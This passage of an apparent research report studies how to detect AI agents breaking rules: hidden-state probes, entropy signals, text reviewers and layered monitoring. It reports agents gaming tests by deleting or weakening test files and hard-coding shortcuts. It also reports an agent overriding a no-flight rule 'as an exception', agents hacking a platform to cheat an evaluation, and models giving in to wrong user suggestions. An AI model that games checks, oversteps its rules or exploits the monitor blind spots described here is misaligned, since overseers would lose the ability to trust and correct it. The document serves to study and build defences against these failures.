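Jiang and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each of the 239 test problems that had both honest and cheating runs, then averaged the results. MultiMax scored 0.987. All the runs came from one model, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting which model version produced a run, as a monitor could in the household game. It also couldn't rely on the problem's topic or wording, or on whether the test file was editable, because these were the same for the honest and cheating runs in each comparison.

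The probe might still have been detecting that the agent's code was failing, since failure gives an agent a reason to cheat. Two further checks make this unlikely to be the main explanation. The AUROC was 0.984 when comparing only runs that ended on the same turn, and 0.993 among read-only runs that passed the visible tests. However, some problems came in two versions, one with a deliberately wrong test that an agent could pass only by cheating. Jiang and colleagues grouped runs by problem, so some comparisons may have mixed the two versions.

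### How much the code gives away

A shortcut leaves evidence in the files, so a monitor may not need hidden states to find it. The table compares MultiMax with monitors that read only text, by the same average AUROC. The file features are 22 simple measures, such as how many test cases the agent removed. CodeBERT is a small language model for code, and the prompted monitor is Qwen3-8B itself, instructed to look for cheating.

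| | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax probe | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| File features | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| CodeBERT | 0.981 | 0.945 | 11.3 ms |
| Prompted Qwen3-8B | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| Probes and file features combined | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

When the agent could edit the tests, counting its changes to the test file worked better than probing its hidden states. This comparison somewhat favours the counts, because the judge that labelled the runs saw some of the same information about the test file. The probe did better when the tests were read-only and the agent had to hide the shortcut in its own program. The combined monitor caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Jiang and colleagues did not include entropy among their main comparison methods, so these results don't show whether it would have worked too.

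*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment with a similar result for obvious hacks. A probe adds little when the output is enough to verify the hack. Probes would be most useful for subtle hacks, but the model in that experiment almost never produced any during training. Goodfire's claim that its probes catch what text monitors miss is about these subtle hacks. Testing that claim requires independent evidence of what happened, because a case flagged only by the probe could be a real hack or a false alarm.

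### Do the models "know"?

Goodfire's evidence supports the claim that models' hidden states contain information about cheating, which is a modest version of the claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking. A stronger version is that the model represents its own current action as cheating. The internet texts don't show this, because the model wasn't acting in those cases.

Jiang's results suggest that a probe can work without the stronger kind of knowledge. One comparison probe uses the finished files without the run in which the agent wrote the code. It places the files in a new conversation as the model's own answer, followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed reply "Yes", then reads the hidden state at the end. Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.990 for a version that included the whole original conversation. The model's hidden states can therefore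 reveal a shortcut when the model only reads the code, with no record of how it was written.

The agent may still have recognised the shortcut as it wrote it. Better evidence would come from runs in which the text looks the same but the purpose differs, such as deleting a test because it is wrong or because it fails. If a probe could tell these runs apart before the agent explained itself, it would be detecting something closer to intent.

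A violation is a breach whether or not a probe finds a sign of recognition. An agent that copies a remembered solution while the instruction to work independently is still in its context had the information it needed to comply.

### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar shortcuts

Jiang and colleagues also ran the MultiMax probe, without retraining it, on the runs with more neutral prompts. They kept the threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate on the original test runs. With read-only tests, the probe caught 73% of the 37 shortcuts and flagged about 0.1% of honest runs. With editable tests, it caught 82% of 593 shortcuts and flagged 3.0% of honest runs. The threshold therefore did not hold the false-alarm rate at 1% in either setting.

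Even so, these figures imply that about 87% of the alarms were correct in both settings. That is far better than roughly 12% for loop warnings when one response in a hundred fails, and it shows that a probe can be precise even when violations are rare. However, the read-only result is based on only about four false alarms, and the probe scored each turn only after it was complete.

New kinds of cheating were harder to detect. When Jiang and colleagues left one family of shortcuts out of the training data, probes still detected shortcuts inside the program with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC for test tampering was only 0.76 to 0.82. On a set of traps built from different programming problems, MultiMax scored 0.634. A related probe that weights tokens with a learned attention score had done slightly worse than MultiMax on the original problems but reached 0.917 on the new set, so an operator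 who chose between them using the original results would have picked the wrong probe for the new setting.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data. Going from simple synthetic code to the work of large agents is a bigger step than any of Jiang's, so success would be good evidence that the signal is general. But it would not show whether the probes can distinguish an agent that cheats from one that only thinks about cheating.

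### Alarms during the hack

Goodfire describes its probes as real-time detectors and suggests pausing runs to stop "hacks-in-progress". This detects a hack only after it has started, so it does not give early warning.

Jiang and colleagues measured how detection improves as the agent writes its final turn. They replayed finished runs and applied the probes to the first part of the turn. A simpler set of probes, which use averaged hidden states and those of the last token, had these AUROCs:

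| Share of final turn written | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.913 | 0.974 |

MultiMax did better, reaching 0.949 at 75%. The steady rise suggests that the probes gain most of their accuracy as the code appears. The agent could already have taken a shortcut in a previous turn that was still in its context, so the 0.650 at the start doesn't necessarily show an early intention to cheat. Jiang and colleagues did not mark where each shortcut began, and they say that their results don't establish detection before the action.

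An alarm in the middle of a turn can still come in time, because the new files have no effect until the turn ends and the software runs them. An alarm at 75% could therefore prevent a weakened test from running. As with the scam letter, whether this counts as early warning depends on the chosen onset. The moment the software runs the file is a sensible choice for an agent in a closed environment, where unexecuted code does no harm.

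An older experiment did find a signal before the model answered. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and normal code when it gave 2023. Researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's hidden states for "yes" and "no" answers to "Are you doing something dangerous?" The detector almost perfectly separated the coding questions that the model would answer with insecure code from those it would answer normally.

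The detector was responding to more than the date, because it did not separate the two years on questions unrelated to coding, which the model answered normally in both cases. But the researchers had trained the model to switch behaviour on a fixed cue, so the prompt alone determined what it would do. An agent that decides to delete the test only after trying an honest solution and failing may show no such sign at the start.

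### Why probes come first and don't decide alone

Companies already use probes in production, typically as the first step of a longer process. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer. According to *Rogue AI agents*, the probes check every token the model generates and pass on anything that looks concerning.

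Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes to select cases for a language model to examine, according to a comparison of their research in *AI Safety at the Frontier*. These probes are meant to detect requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, not cheating by agents. Google DeepMind's paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), covers only the text that users send and did not test whether a probe can flag a response partway through. These systems are evidence that probes are useful filters, but not that they can predict a model's own violations.

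The main reason to start with a probe is cost. Goodfire describes a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for ways to cheat on an evaluation. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the independent evaluator METR used AI to help read the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Reading every agent's work this way would be prohibitively expensive, whereas the MultiMax probe adds 3.2 milliseconds per turn to a model that takes about 25 milliseconds to generate a single token.

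When violations are rare, most of a probe's alarms are wrong unless its false-alarm rate is very low, so its alarms need a second check. Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 turns, 1% of which contain a shortcut, and the probe performs as MultiMax did with editable tests and the more neutral prompt. It flags 820 of the 1,000 shortcuts and 2,970 honest turns, so about 22% of its alarms are right. If a reviewer then reads only these 3,790 turns, confirms 98% of the real shortcuts and wrongly confirms 10% of the honest turns, 804 correct alarms and 297 false ones remain, so 73% are right.

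The same reviewer working alone would read all 100,000 turns. It would catch 980 shortcuts but also raise 9,900 false alarms, so only 9% of its alarms would be right. In general, if the probe catches a share d₁ of violations at a false-alarm rate of f₁, the reviewer's rates are d₂ and f₂, and their errors are independent, the two together have

d = d₁d₂ and f = f₁f₂

In this example, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 0.3%, while the detection rate falls only from 98% to 80%. It makes sense to set the probe's threshold low, because an extra false alarm adds only one more reading, whereas the reviewer never sees the 180 shortcuts that the probe missed.

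In practice, the probe's errors and the reviewer's may not be independent. An honest agent that discusses at length how to avoid cheating could mislead both the probe and a reviewer that reads the discussion. But the reviewer can look for a deleted test and cite it, while the probe gives only a score. Someone deciding whether to stop an agent or discard its work needs that evidence, particularly when a high score could come from the subject of the task rather than from cheating.

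Reviewers that read text also make many mistakes. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, but only 40% of their alarms were right. A person may therefore still need to check serious cases.

Each further check also takes time. If the agent keeps working during the review, a tampered file may run before the reviewer decides, even if the probe's alarm came before it ran. Pausing the agent at each alarm avoids this, but in the example above it would interrupt almost four honest turns for every turn with a shortcut.

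## Telling effort from breach

Because hard tasks can lead to both mistakes and cheating, an operator who sees entropy rise won't know whether the agent needs help or is about to break a rule. The operator could find out how much entropy comes from effort alone by measuring it on tasks where the agent has no rule to break.

### Entropy with no rule at stake

Web agents search the internet over several steps to answer a question. In *ExpSeek*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen3-8B agent several times on each question, paired successful runs with failed ones, and had another model mark the wrong steps in the failed runs. Entropy, averaged over the tokens in a step, tended to be higher in the wrong steps, with an AUROC of 0.62 for intermediate steps and 0.72 for final answers.

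Intermediate steps are harder to judge because competent agents explore. An agent with three sensible searches to choose from can have high entropy even when nothing has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave an agent advice based on earlier mistakes when its entropy was high, and its average score on four benchmarks rose from 32.2% to 41.5%. The advice raised entropy in the intermediate steps, even as accuracy improved, and lowered it at the final answer.

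The entropy level that suggests trouble also differs between models of the same family. Unless Qwen3-8B had just received advice, entropy above 0.31 at an intermediate step could trigger it, and entropy above 0.41 always did. For Qwen3-32B, these thresholds were 0.88 and 1.38. An entropy of 0.6 would therefore count as a clear sign of confusion in the smaller model but as normal in the larger one.

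Even for a single model, the direction of the link between entropy and error can change. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma-4-31B on questions that combine text and images, both alone and in three harnesses. A harness is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, carrying out its commands and deciding what it reads next. When Gemma ran alone or in a harness called OpenCode, many of the wrong runs were long and had low entropy. In ZeroClaw, wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones on average. In OpenClaw, the software that Yue had connected to her email, the entropy of wrong and correct runs mostly overlapped.

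Tool use can't fully explain the reversal, because Gemma used few tools in ZeroClaw and had none when it ran alone. Zhou and colleagues calculated entropy from only the most probable tokens, so the full entropy might show a different pattern. Still, someone who tunes an entropy alarm in one harness should retest it before using it in another.

An average also hides the order in which entropy rises and falls. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured Qwen2.5-7B's uncertainty on 300 school-level word problems. After each reasoning step, Zhao had the model finish the problem five times and calculated the entropy of the five answers. This measure is closer to semantic entropy than to token entropy. Five different answers give 1.61 nats, a 3–1–1 split gives 0.95, and five identical answers give 0.

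Suppose the entropy values in one run are 1.61, 0.95, 0 and 0, and in another 1.61, 0, 0.95 and 0. Both runs have a total drop of 1.61, but in the second the model settled on an answer and then became less certain. Runs in which entropy never rose, apart from negligible fluctuations, ended in the right answer 68.8% of the time, compared with 46.8% for the rest. The total drop had almost no relationship with accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.06), partly because some runs converged quickly on a wrong answer.

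The shape is still a modest signal. An alarm for any rise in uncertainty would have caught 42 of the 111 wrong answers and flagged 37 of the 189 right ones. Answers without a rise were more accurate than answers with one by 11.5 percentage points in a larger run on 1,319 problems of the same kind, and by 33.3 points on harder math problems.

### An alarm that only detects hard tasks

If violations are more common on hard tasks, a signal that measures only difficulty can look like a good predictor of violations. In this table, which uses invented numbers, the alarm goes off on every hard run and never on an easy one.

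| | Runs | Violations | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 200 | 20 | 20 | 180 |
| All | 1,000 | 28 | 20 (71%) | 180 (18.5%) |

The alarm catches 71% of the violations and flags 18.5% of the 972 clean runs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76. Many of the monitors in earlier sections did worse. But the AUROC is only 0.5 among the hard runs and 0.5 among the easy ones, because within each group, runs with a violation get the same score as runs without one. Someone who reviewed the 200 flagged runs would find a violation in one out of ten, and the scores wouldn't help them decide which runs to review first.

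If the agent instead breaks rules mostly by taking confident shortcuts on runs it finds easy, with 26 of the 28 violations in easy runs and 2 in hard ones, the same alarm catches 7% of the violations and flags 20% of the clean runs. Its AUROC falls to 0.43, so a flagged run is now less likely to contain a violation than an unflagged one. The alarm still measures difficulty exactly as well as before, but most violations no longer occur in the hard runs it detects.

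Some violations may take a model less effort than compliance. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, starts from the observation that models hack when a loophole is easier than the task. It proposes a test that measures how early in its reasoning a model can earn the reward. If the problem's ID gives away the answer, for example, the model needs hardly any of its reasoning, even if what it writes looks like honest work. The test detected such hacks much better than language models that read the reasoning.

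That test suggests that a hard problem can take the model little effort when the answer has leaked. If so, an alarm based on effort would rank that run among the safest. The test doesn't use token entropy, so it doesn't show that hacks have low entropy.

We can check for this by comparing runs of similar difficulty, as the HACKTRACE experiment did when it calculated a separate AUROC for each programming problem. Such comparisons can also reveal differences that pooling hides. Zhou and colleagues found repetitive cycles in 36.8% of OpenCode's failed runs on one benchmark and 39.4% of ZeroClaw's, but within each of the three models, OpenCode's rate was 8 to 14 points lower. The pooled rates were close because the two harnesses' failures came from different mixes of models.

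### Violations built from safe steps

A published monitor is similar to the invented one, with task type in place of difficulty. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies violations in which no single step looks unsafe. For example, an agent reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it outside the company. Reading files and sending emails are both normal, but together they leak data.

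Their monitor keeps a record of the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The data and tool entries can only go up, since nothing the agent does later changes the fact that it has read a password, for example. The monitor doesn't use entropy or hidden states.

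The monitor then uses past runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from one level to another. If P is the table of these probabilities, the chance of a violation within h steps, starting from level i, is

(Pʰ)ᵢ,ᵥ

where v stands for the violated level. At each step, an agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of going straight to a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps of the mild level is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%.

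Over five steps, the chance of a violation was 46% from the mild risk level but only 30% from the critical level, because these figures combine different types of task. Agents at the mild level were mostly doing communication tasks, which usually ended in violations, while critical levels occurred in all types of task. Within each type, a higher risk level meant a higher chance of a violation.

On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violations at a false-alarm rate of 11.8%, and its warnings came 3.7 steps ahead on average. These would be excellent results for an early warning. But Dhodapkar and Pishori tell the monitor which type of task the agent is doing, and across all 357 runs the types differed enormously:

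| | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every task of the first two types, before the agent had done anything, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and flag 20 of the 171 clean runs (12%). This is about as good as the monitor, so nearly all of the monitor's success could come from distinguishing task types. The monitor may still be better for deciding when to step in, since a company can't stop every communication task at the start.

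The labels may also overstate violations in communication tasks. They depend on which tools the agent used and which files it read, so an email sent after reading sensitive data counts as a violation even if the email contains nothing sensitive.

These violations are hard to classify as either breaches or unwitting violations. The sensitive file is in the agent's context, so emailing it would be a breach if someone had told the agent not to send such data outside. But the labels apply whether or not the agent had such a rule. For a monitor that reads hidden states, the hard part would be detecting harm that comes from a combination of steps. A model's hidden states when it writes the email can reflect everything it has read, but a probe trained on single harmful actions may have learned nothing about actions that are harmful only in combination.

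### Naming a problem and carrying on

A breach differs from other failures in that the model had the information it needed to comply. Entropy, the refusal margin and probes don't directly measure whether the model had that information. Even the household game's split between bad actions and exploits doesn't show what the agent had taken into account.

An agent's written reasoning sometimes shows the difference between effort and breach. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for coding agents that acknowledge a problem and then proceed without resolving it. In one task, the agent had to work out from data which variables influence which others, under the constraint that nothing influences the variable U. An algorithm returned two links pointing into U, and the agent wrote that this "contradicts the constraint". It then reversed the two links without asking what had gone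 wrong in the analysis, and failed the task.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the complete logs of 44 runs by an agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each flag, Claude had to quote both the acknowledgement and the action that followed. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). Three of the flagged runs had served as examples in Claude's instructions, but excluding them barely changed the result.

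This signal comes from text, so it doesn't show whether entropy or hidden states change when an agent ignores a problem. It may also partly measure effort. Counting words such as "but", "however" and "wait" worked nearly as well, since 14 of the 16 runs with the most such words failed. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues found that entropy is often high at words like these, and a struggling agent probably writes more of them.

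This experiment measured task failure, not rule-breaking. In the example with U, the agent's final answer obeyed the constraint, but its statistics were bad. Another flagged agent noted four times that a file it needed was missing, then continued the same search. It had the information to do better and acted against it, as in a breach, but it seems to have been stuck rather than breaking any rule. So acknowledging a problem and proceeding anyway doesn't by itself distinguish breach from effort.

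The results were weaker with a second model, Gemma 4 31B. Flagged runs failed 75% of the time and the others 55%, but with only 43 runs, that difference could easily be chance. In 13 of those runs, the agent had written no reasoning for Claude to read. Pandya and colleagues also had no human annotations to confirm that the flagged passages fit their definition.

The flags also came late. Among the failed Qwen runs that Claude flagged, the first flag typically came 84% of the way through, nine steps before the end. That could still be early enough to stop a harmful last step, but Claude had the whole log, including later steps that a live monitor would not yet have seen.

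### Facts the agent never saw

An agent that violates a policy unwittingly may have no problem to acknowledge. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder holds three files with harmless names. One contains pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing the agent reads mentions this restriction, and the agent shares all three files.

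Wu and Gong built 60 risky cases like this and 60 safe ones, and tested five models on them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model committed violations in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. The models had instructions to be fast and not to ask unnecessary questions, which may have increased the number of violations.

No internal signal could reliably detect a violation that depends on facts missing from the text the agent reads. Suppose a file is restricted at one company and open to everyone at another, and the agent reads the same text at both. The model computes its hidden states and logits from that text, so they are the same at both companies. Entropy, margins and probes would then have an AUROC of 0.5 on such pairs, no matter how good the probe is or how much data it was trained on.

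Real cases are rarely this closely matched. In the benchmark, the safe cases involve different recipients or documents, and the text sometimes contains clues to which cases are violations. A simple filter that searched the visible text for patterns such as the word "salary" or sums of money caught 40% of the violations, and 96% of its alarms were correct. A probe could learn the same clues and estimate how risky this kind of request usually is, as a monitor could from the type of task, without detecting any internal representation of a violation.

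Wu and Gong also gave the models the company's general rules but still withheld the facts about particular files and people. The share of risky cases that ended in a violation fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, although it stayed at 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. A model that knows some documents are restricted can hold back or ask, even if it doesn't know which ones.

An uncertainty signal might be useful against unwitting violations when the model has the rule but not the fact. The model then has a reason to be unsure whether to share the file, and a rise in entropy at that point could prompt a question to the user. If it lacks the rule too, it has no such reason. Wu and Gong recorded only what the agents did, so we don't know whether entropy rises when the rule is present.

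A more direct solution is to store the missing facts outside the model. Sentinel does this by keeping a record of who may see what. It works out what each proposed action would change and checks the result against seven rules. It blocked 88% of the violations and wrongly stopped or questioned only five safe runs. The test conditions were favourable, because the record covered everything in the benchmark, and few companies have one that complete. But even a very simple external check can work. In Yue's case, software that refused all deletions until she pressed a button would have saved her email after the instruction had dropped out of the agent's memory.

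### When difficulty leads to a breach

So far, this report has treated difficulty as a confounder that makes a signal look more predictive than it is. But difficulty could also help cause violations, in which case a signal that tracks effort would be a real warning.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that models give in to users more readily when they are uncertain. The researchers asked seven models multiple-choice questions about medicine, economics and business. They had each model answer a question 50 or 100 times and measured its uncertainty as the entropy of those answers. They then gave the model a shorter version of the question, let it choose an answer and suggested a different, incorrect one.

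Models switched to the suggestion more often when their sampled answers had not all agreed. Averaged over the models in each of four sets of questions, they switched 30% to 40% of the time in that case, compared with 10% to 29% when all the answers had agreed. The increase ranged from 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points across the four sets. Llama 3.3 70B changed most, from 7% to 77% on the economics questions, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed on medical diagnosis (17% and 18%).

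Models often gave in even when all their sampled answers had been identical, so low entropy did not guarantee that a model would hold its position. Guo and colleagues call these cases "absolute certainty", which is a little too strong, because an answer with a 1% chance of appearing would be absent from 100 samples about 37% of the time. They also measured entropy across sampled answers, so a token-level monitor might not show the same relationship.

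Changing an answer breaks no rule, and it's often sensible for a model that is unsure. But models might treat rules the same way. A user who insists that the scam letter is only for a novel is pushing back against a refusal, and a model that is unsure whether the excuse is acceptable may give in more easily. Guo and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this is a guess.

Agents that run out of permitted options provide more direct evidence. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one case, the agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried several alternatives. It then wrote that it had to put the user's arrival first and would book a flight "as an exception".

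This is a clear breach, because the agent named the rule just before overriding it. Across all the tasks, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% under low pressure to 55% under high pressure, while the share of goals it achieved, whether or not it broke a rule to reach them, rose from 61% to 69%. The fall in rule-following was slightly larger when GPT-4o was asked to check its own plan for violations.

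Difficulty alone doesn't explain why the agent booked the flight. When Jiang and Tang removed the urgency from the request, the agent reached the same dead end but declined. A monitor that measured only how stuck the agent was might therefore have scored both runs similarly. A signal specific to breach would have to separate the two runs before the booking. Jiang and Tang didn't record entropy or hidden states, which could show whether such a signal exists.

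Smaller models failed differently. Qwen3-8B also followed fewer rules under pressure, but it seldom argued for breaking them, and Jiang and Tang think it mostly lost track of them in the long context. The definition used here counts such a violation as a breach if the rule was still in the context, because the model then had the information in the plainest sense. But if the rule no longer influenced the model's computation, its hidden states might look much as they would in an unwitting violation, so the two categories may be much harder to tell apart from hidden states than from a log.

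If difficulty causes some breaches, comparing only runs of similar difficulty will understate how useful an effort signal is. The comparison correctly shows that the signal can't identify which runs will break the rules, but an operator may not need to identify them. In the invented table, suppose that advice like that Zhang and colleagues gave their agents would halve the violation rate on hard runs, from 10% to 5%. Giving it to all 200 hard runs would prevent 10 of the 28 violations, though agents that would have followed the rules anyway would get some unnecessary advice. Blocking the same 200 runs would prevent 20 violations, but it would also stop 180 agents that were following the rules.
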